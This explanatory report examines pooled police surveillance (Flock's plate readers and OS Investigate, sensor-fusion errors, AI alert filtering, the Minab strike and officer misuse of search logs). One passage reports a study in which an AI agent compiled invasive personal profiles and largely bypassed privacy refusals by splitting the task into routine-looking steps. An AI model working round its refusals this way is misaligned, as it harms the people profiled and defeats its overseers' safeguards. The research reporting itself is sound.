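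Border Patrol uses a version of this with license plate readers. Its algorithm flags vehicles by their origin, destination and route, and agents have stopped, searched and sometimes arrested people as a result, according to PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025). Combining different kinds of sensor, as in the warehouse example, should reveal subtler departures from normal patterns, but that example is hypothetical.

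### Searching for a behavior instead of a suspect

When feeds are held in separate systems, an officer has to ask a system's owner for something specific, so a search usually starts with a license plate or a suspect. If the feeds are pooled, the officer can instead search for a behavior and find the people who fit it.

NACDL, the US association of criminal defense lawyers, breaks such a search into two steps. An officer first assumes that a driving pattern indicates crime, for instance that short trips between certain places indicate drug dealing. The software then compares that pattern with the movements of everyone in the database. A search for one plate also runs through many records, but it doesn't analyze how the other drivers behave.

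Schneier's *Applying AI to License Plate Surveillance* quotes a report on an early case, in which Westchester County police used AI to examine the driving patterns of anyone who passed one of 480 cameras over two years. The cameras scanned more than 16 million plates a week. The software picked out a driver named Zayas, whose car, according to a prosecutor's filing, had made nine trips from Massachusetts to parts of New York in under a year, with short stays. Police stopped the car in March 2022 and found 112 grams of crack cocaine, a pistol and $34,000. Zayas later pleaded guilty.

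The software was right about Zayas, but one success does not show how many other drivers fit the same pattern. A driver who makes nine short trips a year to another state could also be visiting a parent in a nursing home.

Officers also search for much more ordinary behavior. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) reports on 1,200 logs in which police used loitering labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot.

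### OS Investigate

Flock's OS Investigate, previously called Night Shift, would make it routine to search by behavior. In August 2026, WIRED's reporters and a security researcher known as Buchodi reconstructed its interface from code they found through Flock's login pages. The code contained prompts, search forms and intended workflows, but not the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*. The reconstruction is good evidence of what Flock has designed, but weaker evidence of how well it works or which searches the servers would block.

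The tool comes with 69 prewritten prompts, which officers can edit (Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates* gives the count). WIRED found 19 that focus on patterns, and 14 of those need no plate, name or physical description. These are some of the searches the press reports describe:

| What the officer starts with | What the tool looks for |
|---|---|
| A license plate | Other vehicles seen near it |
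| A neighborhood, the last 14 days and certain hours | The vehicles seen there most often, as possible witnesses |
| A pattern of shop visits | Vehicles that went to three or more shops in three days |
| An arrest history | People arrested more than twice in two years, with their homes on a map and a detailed "workup" on three of them |
| A physical description and an area drawn on a map | People who match the description |

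Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* describes the last search. For vehicle searches, the tool filters out buses, semi-trucks, trailers and business vans, which leaves mostly private drivers. It prompts the officer for a reason but does not appear to require any particular detail.

The tool can combine plate reads with police case files, dispatch logs, arrest records, ballistics results and commercial identity databases. It can link a plate to a name, an address, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts. The witness search would therefore need no manual lookup to turn a list of frequently seen cars into a list of named people who are not suspected of anything.

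The tool can also produce leads unattended. *Amplified Intelligence* (Langley, 2025) gives the example of an investigator who notices that suspects carry stolen goods across the Bay Bridge between San Francisco and Oakland each night. The investigator describes this pattern, and the software finds matching vehicles, runs further searches and delivers a list of leads before the next shift. Langley presents this as help with the tedious middle of an investigation, and says that a sheriff's office in Georgia used related AI tools to connect a gas station theft to five cold cases. That is a benefit if the connections were right, though the example comes from Flock's chief executive.

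People who reviewed the tool for WIRED disagreed about it. A serving officer felt "slightly uncomfortable" about the witness search but thought police should use every tool available. Buchodi thought it might be quite useful to investigators but could flag a lot of innocent activity. Chad Marlow, an ACLU attorney, objected that officers can steer the result through their wording, since asking it to "Find me criminal patterns" presupposes that some exist.

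Flock did not dispute the features. It told WIRED that OS Investigate is a separate product from its plate readers, is still in development with a small group of agencies, and may change before any wider release. It also described the tool as a way to work across information that agencies can already access.

Flock has long told the public that its cameras "cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals". Even if that is true of a plate reader alone, a separate product that joins its records to an identity database can identify the driver. Officers with access to each source separately also never had a practical way to find out which cars had visited three shops in three days and who owned them.

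### Searching for people in plain language

Police already use Flock's FreeForm search to look for people on foot. 404 Media found that departments had done this at least hundreds of times, with descriptions such as "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some searches covered many hundreds of pooled cameras at once, and some referred to the target's race or to signs of political affiliation. The search logs do not show how often the results included the right person.

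Flock Safety (2025) says that FreeForm, which also works with other companies' video systems, can search for people on video feeds but not on plate reader feeds. In the same announcement, the company promised a free software update that would let every existing Flock plate reader record video. Whether a camera can be used to search for people may therefore depend on software rather than new equipment.

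A description can also serve as a standing alert, as in Axon's Sentries. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* describes a "watch list" that monitors chosen cameras until someone matching a description, such as "person wearing scrubs", appears. The software blocks some terms about race, ethnicity and religion, but an officer could get around the blocklist by describing a type of head covering instead of naming a faith.

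Searches with broad descriptions return too many images to review. With Flock's Smart Sort tool, an officer marks the first dozen or so images as good or bad matches, and the software reorders the rest. Langley says that in one test this cut thousands of possible vehicles to 169 in minutes. The time needed to review results has limited vague searches in practice, and tools like this weaken that limit.

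### The price of following someone

Cost limits how many people an agency can follow, even when the method is old. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what US federal agents would spend to follow one suspect around the clock without being noticed. For pursuit by car, they assumed five cars with one agent in each, so that someone could follow whichever way the suspect turned. At $50 an hour per agent and $5 an hour per car, this came to $275 an hour.

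| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | $0.04 | $30 |

Over four weeks, following someone with five cars cost 770 times as much as using a GPS tracker. The FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers deployed when the Supreme Court ruled on their use in 2012. Following that many people with teams of five would have required about 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 the FBI employed.

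These prices are historical and exclude equipment and the work of reviewing the data. Someone had to read four weeks of GPS points and decide what they meant, which an AI agent can now do. Pooled systems also remove the need to choose a target in advance, as someone must do before attaching a GPS tracker. A plate reader network already holds the recent trips of people nobody suspected at the time. The sensors also cost little per person recorded, because so many people pass them. In 2025, Flock offered to add a video camera to an existing plate reader for $500 a year, or about six cents an hour, plus installation.

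Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, measured what it costs an agent to collect and interpret scattered facts about a person, using public web pages and posts rather than sensor feeds. They gave the agent only the names and main affiliations of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. The agent searched the web, scored each result for relevance and novelty, read the promising pages and images, and updated a list of facts. It then combined sources to draw conclusions and used the gaps in the list to plan its next searches.

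| Who searched | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

The Gemini agent cost less than $3 per person. It found about six times as many correct facts as the experts did, but a typical profile also contained about seven false claims. With GPT-4.1, a typical profile contained about 21 false claims. Newer models may well do better.

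Instructions to refuse privacy-related tasks made almost no difference. The highest refusal rate was 6.9%, for GPT-4o at one stage of the process. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agent dividing the work into requests that look like routine processing, such as scoring a search result or extracting facts from a page.

In a second study, 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds checked their own profiles. The agent found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and 92% were correct. One volunteer had posted on weekdays from cafés around an office in one city and regularly on weekends from another city. The agent inferred a weekly commute and the location of the family home from these posts, and estimated the person's wealth from the restaurants they visited. The volunteer confirmed the findings, none of which appeared in any single source.

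About half the participants were academics, who have unusually full public records, so the results are probably close to the most that web searches can reveal. But inferring the family home requires only repeated places and times, which plate readers record whether or not the driver posts anything online.

OS Investigate could connect the two kinds of data by linking online accounts to a license plate. If Chen and colleagues' costs applied here, an agent could profile the owners of the 60 cars seen most often in a neighborhood for less than $180, while following just one of them would have cost $275 an hour.

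## How can a pooled picture be wrong, and how do its errors reach people?

The low-cost profiles that Chen and colleagues' agent compiled typically contained about seven false claims each, and an agent that searches sensors can also make mistakes. Adding feeds removes some errors, mainly those that a second sensor would not share. Other errors remain. One report can arrive by two routes and look like two, software can attach a record to the wrong person, and an entry can be out of date. Whether such an error harms anyone depends largely on how the people who receive it act on it.

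### When a second sensor helps

Suppose a system scans one million passers-by, 100 of whom are wanted by the police. It detects 90% of those 100 people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That produces 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of the alerts are right. Most alerts are false because the false positive rate applies to 999,900 people, while the detection rate applies to only 100.

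Suppose a second check then reviews every alert. It also recognizes 90% of real targets, but it wrongly accepts 1% of strangers, ten times the first system's rate. If its mistakes are independent of the first system's, 81 true alerts and 10 false ones remain. Even this less accurate check would then raise the share of correct alerts from less than half to 89%.

This gain depends on the two checks making errors independently. If half of the false alerts have a cause that makes both checks fail, such as glare or a close resemblance, those 500 all get through, along with about five of the rest. Only 14% of the alerts that get through are then correct.

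| How the system combines the two checks | True alerts | False alerts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Both must agree, with independent errors | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Both must agree, but half of the false alerts fool both | 81 | 505 | 14% |
| Either can raise an alert, with independent errors | 99 | about 11,000 | 0.9% |

The last row uses the same two sensors as the second row, but lets either one raise an alert. This finds nearly every target, but correct alerts are far outnumbered by false ones. The number of sensors is therefore a poor guide to accuracy unless the supplier also explains how the software combines them. Even a small proportion of shared errors also makes alerts much less reliable. With these figures, the share of correct alerts falls to 50% once the second check repeats about 7% of the first check's false alerts.

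The same thing happens when sensors measure a position. Engineers describe the uncertainty of an estimate by its variance, the average squared error. If *n* cameras each have variance *σ*² and any two of their errors have correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average is

*σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

If each camera's error has a variance of 4, averaging ten cameras reduces the variance to 0.4 when the errors are uncorrelated, but only to 2.2 when every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, no number of cameras can reduce the variance below 2.

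The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists common reasons why two streams may be correlated: they share a disturbance, they rely on the same map, or one already contains measurements from the other. For example, if ten cameras take the time from a car park clock that runs four minutes fast, they will agree with one another and all be wrong. Fog and glare that affect one camera also affect a second camera on the same wall, but they don't affect a door badge log, so a different kind of sensor is often the better check.

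### Counting the same evidence twice

Double counting means treating two reports that share a source as if they were independent evidence. *State Estimation* (2026) gives the simplest case. Two computers hold copies of one position estimate, and fusion software combines them with the standard formula for independent estimates, which adds the inverses of the variances. If each copy has variance 4, the result is

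1/*P* = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so *P* = 2.

The estimated position has not moved and no sensor has measured anything new, but the software now reports half the variance.

The error grows when systems keep exchanging estimates. *State Estimation* also considers two systems that take turns sending each other their estimates, with the receiver fusing each one as if it were new information. If both start with copies of the same estimate, with a variance of 4, ten such messages would lower the reported variance to about 0.03. If the unit is meters, the typical error the system reports would fall from two meters to 17 centimeters. When a good sensor later places the van two meters from the estimate, the software may reject the reading as impossible.

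Covariance intersection is a method for combining estimates when nobody knows how closely their errors are related. As *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) presents it, the method replaces the sum with a weighted average:

*P*⁻¹ = *ω* *P*ₐ⁻¹ + (1 − *ω*) *P*ᵦ⁻¹,

where *P*ₐ and *P*ᵦ are the uncertainties of the two estimates and *ω* is a weight between 0 and 1. For a position on a map, each *P* is a covariance matrix, which records the variance in each direction and how the errors in different directions are related. With two copies of variance 4, any choice of *ω* gives 1/*P* = 1/4, so the reported variance stays at 4.

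When two estimates of a single number are combined, covariance intersection can do no better than the more certain of the two. When the estimates are positions on a map, the result can be more certain overall than either one. For example, one camera might locate a van well across the street (variance 1) but poorly along it (variance 16), while another does the reverse. With *ω* at one half, the combined variance is about 1.9 in both directions. Treating the cameras as independent would give 0.94, which would be correct if they were.

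Covariance intersection wastes information when the estimates are independent. Two independent estimates, each with variance 4, should combine to a variance of 2, but covariance intersection still gives 4. Split covariance intersection reduces this waste by separating the part of each error known to be independent from the part that may be shared.

Most of what an AI agent reads comes with no estimate of its error. Suppose a caller reports a red van at a burglary. The dispatcher logs the call, a detective copies it into a case file, and an officer uses the file to set an alert. An agent that searches all three finds three records that agree. If the odds that the van was involved were 1 to 100 before the call, and the call makes them 20 times higher, the probability is about 17%. An agent that counts the call three times would multiply by 20 three times and get 99%.

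Covariance intersection cannot fix this, because the three records are text. The software would have to track where each record came from, so that the agent could recognize that all three came from one caller. Flock's OS Investigate could easily run into this problem, because it draws on both dispatch logs and case files.

### Wrong links and old records

A false link between two records attaches one person's history to another person. A missed link splits one person's history in two, which can hide an alibi. Pooling gives software more chances to make either error.

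If two neighbors have 200 sensor records each, software that compares every record of one with every record of the other makes 40,000 comparisons. Even if it wrongly matches only one pair in 100,000, there is about a 33% chance of at least one false link. With 400 records each, the chance rises to about 80%, so software that merges two histories after a single link would usually mix these neighbors up. The software can reduce the risk by requiring several links, or by rejecting any merger that would put one person in two places at once, as Kondor and colleagues did with phones and transit cards.

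The best-documented false links come from license plate readers, which can misread a plate and connect a car to another vehicle's record. The Innocence Project (2026), which works to free wrongfully convicted people, collected such cases in a brief to a US appeals court. The brief supports two people who are suing Norfolk, Virginia, over its Flock cameras, so it concentrates on failures. In San Francisco in 2009, a reader mistook a 3 for a 7, and several officers surrounded Denise Green at gunpoint. None had checked that her plate matched the stolen one. In Toledo, Ohio, in 2024, an officer set a police dog on Brandon Upchurch after a misread, as he was getting out of his truck. His injuries led him to lose his job as a forklift driver, and then his home.

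How often license plate readers make such errors is disputed. IPVM measured a 10% error rate in a Flock camera in 2021. Flock called the findings flawed and says its accuracy is in the high 90s in percentage terms, although one of its representatives told an Iowa city council in 2025 that it was about 90%.

Most misread license plates do no harm because the wrong number isn't on an alert list. If a city's cameras read a million plates a day and misread 5% of them, they produce 50,000 wrong numbers. If one in 10,000 possible numbers is on a list, about five of those misreads set off an alert each day, or about 1,800 a year. A second plate reader may not catch these errors, because a dirty or tilted plate can cause the same misreading twice.

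Even a correctly read plate can lead police to the wrong person if the list is out of date. Police in Jackson Township, Ohio, detained Michael Smith because a Flock alert tied his plate to a search for a missing child. Cleveland police had already found the child in a hospital and closed the case, but they had left the plate in the database. Another driver, Brian Hofer, was in a rental car that an alert still listed as stolen after its owner had recovered it. Agencies that share a list all receive a new entry at once, and they must all receive its removal too.

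Wrong conclusions can also come from records that are each correct. A Colorado officer accused Christiana Elser of stealing a package after a Flock camera placed her truck near the house and doorbell video showed someone who generally resembled her. The camera record was correct, because Elser had driven through the area to see her tailor. The officer treated these two weak clues as enough and refused to look at the dashboard video and GPS data she had to prove her innocence. Pooling more feeds might have prevented the accusation if the officer had been willing to use them to clear her.

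Few agencies publish how often their alerts prove useful. According to a study that the Innocence Project cites, 99.7% of plate reader hits in Piedmont, California, from 2013 to 2019 gave investigators no lead. This shows how rarely hits there were useful, but it isn't an error rate, because a reader may correctly record a stolen car that has left town by the time anyone looks.

### Connections that the model invents or misses

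An AI agent adds its own errors when it combines information from several videos. If three cameras film one van, the agent may report three vans. It may also mistake two different vans for the same one. These errors are in addition to planning failures like those in the IoT-Brain tests, where a language model often could not turn a map into a walkable route.

Current models are built mainly for one video at a time. According to *A Skill-augmented Agentic Framework and Benchmark for Multi-Video Understanding* (2026), they typically handle several videos by joining the frames into one sequence, so the model has to keep track of which camera each frame came from. The same paper says that 2025 benchmarks such as CVBench and MVU-Eval began to test reasoning across videos, but that researchers have tested less thoroughly whether models can recognize the same identity in different videos.

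Shah, Sharan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossView*, put 6,000 questions about footage from two to eight simultaneous cameras to 11 models. Some questions used the surveillance dataset MEVA. They asked, for example, how many different people appeared, what happened first, or which camera had the best view of an event. These are the results on the surveillance questions:

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Best score among the 11 models |
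|---|---|---|
| Counting people or objects | 27.8% | 47.8% |
| Choosing the best camera | 34.8% | 38.6% |
| Judging where things are | 31.6% | 49.0% |
| Relating events in time | 23.3% | 60.0% |
| Putting events in order | 21.9% | 83.2% |

Guessing would get about 25% of the camera questions right, so even the best model was not far above chance at a decision an agent has to make constantly.

Given driving footage from several cameras, one model placed a construction fence in front of the car when the fence was to the right. Shah and colleagues suggest that two of the cameras saw the fence nearly front-on. The model appears to have judged the pictures separately, without working out how the cameras were arranged.

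The scores are too uneven to rank the models with confidence. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, got the 83.2% for putting events in order but only 11.1% on counting, while the newer Qwen3-8B got 36.7% on ordering. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions from structured data, and no human checked them. Most models saw just 16 frames per camera, so some may have missed the relevant moment. GPT-5.2 is also no longer among the strongest models. *MVPBench* (Bai, Wu and He, 2026), a separate test of 5,000 questions, likewise found that models struggled with several videos at once, so the weakness is not limited to one benchmark.

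Adding camera views sometimes made a model less accurate. When Shah and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B only a car's front camera instead of all six, its score fell from 27.5% to 18.7% on counting but rose from 24.4% to 32.0% on putting events in order. The extra views held information needed for counting but interfered with ordering events. The layout of the images also affected accuracy. Tiling all the surveillance views into one image at each moment raised the same model's accuracy on spatial questions from 17.6% to 34.2% but lowered it on event order by about 12 percentage points.

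Such errors would be hard for an operator to notice, because a written summary like "one van, seen on three cameras" reads the same whether the model matched the van correctly or merged two vehicles. To check, the operator would have to open the clips, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

### Can another model catch the false alarms?

Suppliers try to reduce false alarms by having a second model check each alert before a person sees it. NVIDIA's *How Vision AI Agents Reduce False Positive Alerts in Smart City Monitoring* (2026) describes such a workflow. A conventional detector raises an alert, for instance because something crossed a line. The agent then sends the scene to a vision-language model, prompts it to check whether the event meets the criteria, and filters out the alert if it does not.

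This should work well against errors from crude rules. A line-crossing detector may react to a dog, a plastic bag or a shadow, and a model that can interpret images can dismiss all three. The two checks use different methods, so they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Operators who see hundreds of pointless alerts a day could benefit a great deal.

Checking alerts with a second model should work less well when the image itself is misleading. The second model usually examines video from the camera that raised the alert, so a bad angle, blur or poor light affects both models. Both may then mistake a crumpled object for a gun. The prompt also tells the second model what kind of event to look for, which may make it more likely to accept a doubtful image. Such errors move the system from the 89% row of the table toward the 14% row.

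NVIDIA gives no figures for how many false alerts its workflow removes, and does not discuss whether the two checks make the same errors. A city could measure this by running the second model on 1,000 alerts that staff had found to be false and counting how many it accepted. If it accepted ten, the same 1% that it accepts in ordinary footage, the checks would be close to independent. If it accepted 500, most of the promised benefit would be missing. The city should also run the model on alerts known to be true, because it may also discard real emergencies, which operators would then never see.

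A second camera at another angle, or a different kind of sensor, would provide a more independent check on an alert than running another model on the same frame. Pooled systems have this advantage if the software uses the extra feed to test the alert and not just to look for more evidence for it.

### What people do with an alert

A person who reviews alerts adds another check, but the machine's errors can lead that person to err too. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The Innocence Project argues that this bias combines with tunnel vision, in which investigators who have settled on a suspect disregard evidence of innocence.

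Much of the research the Innocence Project cites comes from medicine and other fields where people work with automated aids. A 2004 experiment by Alberdi and colleagues tested software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. When it failed to mark a cancer, readers who used it were more likely to miss that cancer than readers who worked without it. Goddard and colleagues later reviewed studies of decision support, mostly in health care, and estimated that wrong advice made a wrong decision about 26% more likely. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not reliably prevent it. People monitored automation least carefully when they had other tasks, as staff in a busy crime center usually do.

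None of these studies tested police officers following up on camera alerts, so the size of the effect in a crime center is unknown, though its direction seems likely to be the same.

Reviewers who trust a filter too much can cancel out its benefit. In the example of one million passers-by, the first check produces 1,000 false alerts. Reviewers who know that most alerts are false might catch 95% of them, leaving 50 people for officers to stop by mistake. If the filter is independent of the first check, only ten false alerts reach the reviewers, and even if their trust in the filter leads them to catch just half, officers stop five people by mistake. But if half of the false alerts pass both checks, 505 reach the reviewers labeled "verified". Reviewers who catch half of those would let through about 250 wrongful stops, five times as many as with no filter. Reviewers would presumably become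 warier once they noticed how often the system was wrong, but for that, someone would have to tell them how each stop turned out.

### Aurora: a correct reading of the wrong plate

On August 2, 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped an SUV in a parking lot after a license plate reader flagged it as stolen. Brittney Gilliam was inside with four girls from her family, aged 6 to 17. Officers drew their guns, made the girls lie face down on the pavement and handcuffed two of them. The SUV's plate number matched that of a stolen vehicle, but that vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana, and the SUV had Colorado plates. The family settled for $1.9 million in 2024, according to an Associated Press report cited by the Innocence Project.

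The camera read the number correctly, but the software linked it to a record from another state. Combining a plate reader with a shared list of stolen vehicles makes this kind of record-linking error possible. The stop also happened because officers didn't check the alert properly. An officer could have dismissed it by looking at the state on the plate, or by noticing that the record was for a motorcycle and the vehicle was an SUV. More cameras would not have helped, since another plate reader would have returned the same number and the same wrong match.

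### Baltimore County: an alert that outlived its cancellation

On October 20, 2025, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was sitting outside after football practice with a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's gun detection system, which analyzes video from the school's cameras, mistook the crumpled bag for a gun. Armed officers ordered the student to kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no weapon.

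The school system's security staff had reviewed the alert, seen no gun and canceled it. The principal did not know it had been canceled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for more police. Omnilert said that its system had worked as intended, because its purpose is to send possible threats to people for rapid verification.

That defense is reasonable for the detector alone, since any detector sensitive enough to find most guns will sometimes flag a snack bag. But the arrangement was safe only if the cancellation reached everyone who had heard the alarm. The false alarm came from a single sensor and was followed by a failure of communication between people. Pooling of feeds had no documented part in either. A system that automatically forwards alerts to more people and agencies could repeat the communication failure on a larger scale unless it forwards cancellations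 just as quickly.

### Minab: an old label in a fast system

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), though other counts differ somewhat. The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System to help it hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

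*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven, a pooled military system, as a program for data fusion and decision support that helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that military staff can plan a strike in one program instead of several, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can suggest and rank targets, and it uses language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarize documents.

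The error began years earlier. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labeled the building a military target because it was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Between 2013 and 2016, the school was fenced off from the base, gained playgrounds and was repainted in bright colors, according to Just Security, but the label stayed the same.

In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays this from the Los Angeles Times, which also found that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The central database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

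In this respect, the military had pooled too little data. Software linking the analyst's tool to the target database could have shown the 2019 note beside the building's name. Some targeting experts also want software to compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps. In March 2026, former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that they blamed the people who built the target lists. They argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school.

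A later report, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (September 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on the technology.

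Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26, so outsiders could not check either the company's statement or the anonymous officials' account. Both could be true, because a program can display an old label exactly as designed while its users take the fast, orderly display as a sign that the label was checked recently.

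On the available evidence, the label was out of date, the system that might have corrected it was separate, and the people checking did not catch the error. The reports do not show that an AI model misidentified the school. It is harder to judge how much Maven's speed contributed. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though staff chose many fixed targets and reviewed them beforehand. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted by O'Connor, argues that operators now have very little time to check that each target is legitimate. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. People can also make such errors without AI. In 1988 the crew of a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human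 error.

Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's rate was below 30%. These figures are old and do not explain Minab, where the building was already on file. They matter more for moving or unknown targets, which is where Albergotti says the military mostly uses AI.

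It is also unclear whether Maven has made strikes safer or more dangerous for civilians overall. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) examined its early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after the military introduced the software, but the increase could have had other causes. Better evidence would require the military to record which strikes used AI and what happened to the people there. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when reporters asked about a particular strike, a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI.

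## Who has misused pooled systems, and for what?

A pooled system can also do harm when its records are correct but someone searches them without a proper reason. In documented cases, police officers have tracked people they know, and agencies have run searches that the cameras' owners never agreed to. In Xinjiang, in western China, the government has used a pooled system to watch a whole population. Most of the US evidence concerns license plate readers, because their software logs each search.

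### Officers who track people they know

The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) counted at least 50 law enforcement officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of unauthorized plate reader searches. Of these cases, 46 involved Flock's system. In 26, investigators or prosecutors said officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, their exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. In other cases, they did not say whom the officer had looked up. Flock's large share partly reflects the size of its network, which has more than 120,000 cameras, so the count does not show that its competitors' systems are safer.

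Search logs show that the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, looked up the plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. He worked 15 miles from her home, yet he texted her about her trips to the shops and the doctor, sometimes within minutes. She bought a hidden-camera detector and asked mechanics three times to check her car for trackers. Neither could help, because the cameras were along public roads. State agents arrested the chief in November 2025, and he died before trial.

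Flock lets police departments share their cameras with one another, so a search from one town can cover roads in many others.

Some officers used the system to find out things women had hidden from them. A police lieutenant in Kansas learned where his ex-wife took their children to day care, which she had kept from him out of fear. He pleaded guilty to stalking and computer crime. In Wisconsin, an affidavit alleges that an officer used Flock to check whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic, then texted her that he had verified she hadn't gone. He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct in office.

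Individual officers have been accused of thousands of searches. Morales (2026) reports in *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system* that police in Kentucky arrested an officer accused of tracking his ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) includes an Indiana deputy accused of more than 6,000 illegal searches and a Texas officer accused of more than 10,000. The Institute for Justice is a law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers.

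Other motives appear in the records. A San Jose officer allegedly tracked a domestic violence victim for her abuser. An IT employee at the University of Georgia's police department ran 85 unauthorized searches about a theft at a business and a hit-and-run involving his wife, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). He had administrator access but no authority to investigate.

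### The Texas abortion search

On May 9, 2025, a sergeant in Johnson County, Texas, searched for a woman's car and entered the reason "had an abortion, search for female". The first search went back one week and covered 17,684 cameras. The second went back a month and covered 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks, including some in Illinois and Washington, where the law protects access to abortion.

In Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), the company's chief executive relays the sheriff's account. A family reported that a relative had given herself an abortion and run away, and they feared she was hurt. Deputies searched as widely as they could and found her safe in Dallas. Flock says she was a missing person and "never under criminal investigation".

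The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) later obtained the police records, including a sworn affidavit in which the lead detective describes a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus". The caller was the woman's partner, who contacted the police about two weeks after the abortion. Deputies collected his photographs and the pill packaging, and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. The prosecutors said state law did not allow it. A week later, she came to the sheriff's office to report that her partner had choked her and held a gun to her head. Prosecutors later charged him in connection with the assault.

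The sergeant gave a different motive in his own report, writing that the call made no sense to him and that he feared the partner had hurt the woman and her children. 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock to Search* notes that neither the sergeant nor the earlier police report mentions a worried family. Flock replied that, according to the records, the woman could not be charged.

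EFF campaigns against plate readers, but the affidavit is strong evidence against two parts of Flock's account. Deputies opened an investigation into the abortion and considered charging the woman, and the call came from a partner she accused of violence. The sergeant's motive for the search is less clear from the records. He may have been worried about her, but he wrote his explanation almost a month later, after the search had become a national controversy, and he did not explain the reason he had typed into the log.

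He found her car by combining two systems. He got her address and vehicle details from a commercial database, then used Flock to learn that the car had been in Dallas. The same steps could be used to find an injured person, so no one could tell from the technology alone whether a search was part of a rescue or an investigation. Pooling also meant that the cameras' owners did not decide whether to allow the search. For example, an Illinois police department that had bought cameras to find stolen cars had no chance to refuse the search before it ran.

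### Searches for immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has no contract with Flock, but it can get data by asking local police. 404 Media's *ICE taps into nationwide AI-enabled camera network, data shows* found more than 4,000 searches that state and local police made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. Officers entered reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE". The records came from just one police department, in Danville, Illinois, which had a log of searches of its cameras by outside agencies.

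Federal agencies have also had more direct access to camera data. University of Washington (2025) found that at least eight agencies in Washington state appeared to have shared their Flock networks with Border Patrol in 2025. Border Patrol also appeared to have access to data from at least ten others that had not explicitly authorized it. Flock says that its pilot programs with two federal agencies have ended and that ICE has no "direct access" (NPR, 2026).

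Plate readers can also flag people without anyone running a search, because they check plates against alert lists known as "hotlists". Many of these lists come from a national FBI database. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) reports that one list in use across the country targets immigrants on ICE's behalf. A town that connects its cameras to the FBI's lists to catch stolen cars may therefore also be looking for immigrants.

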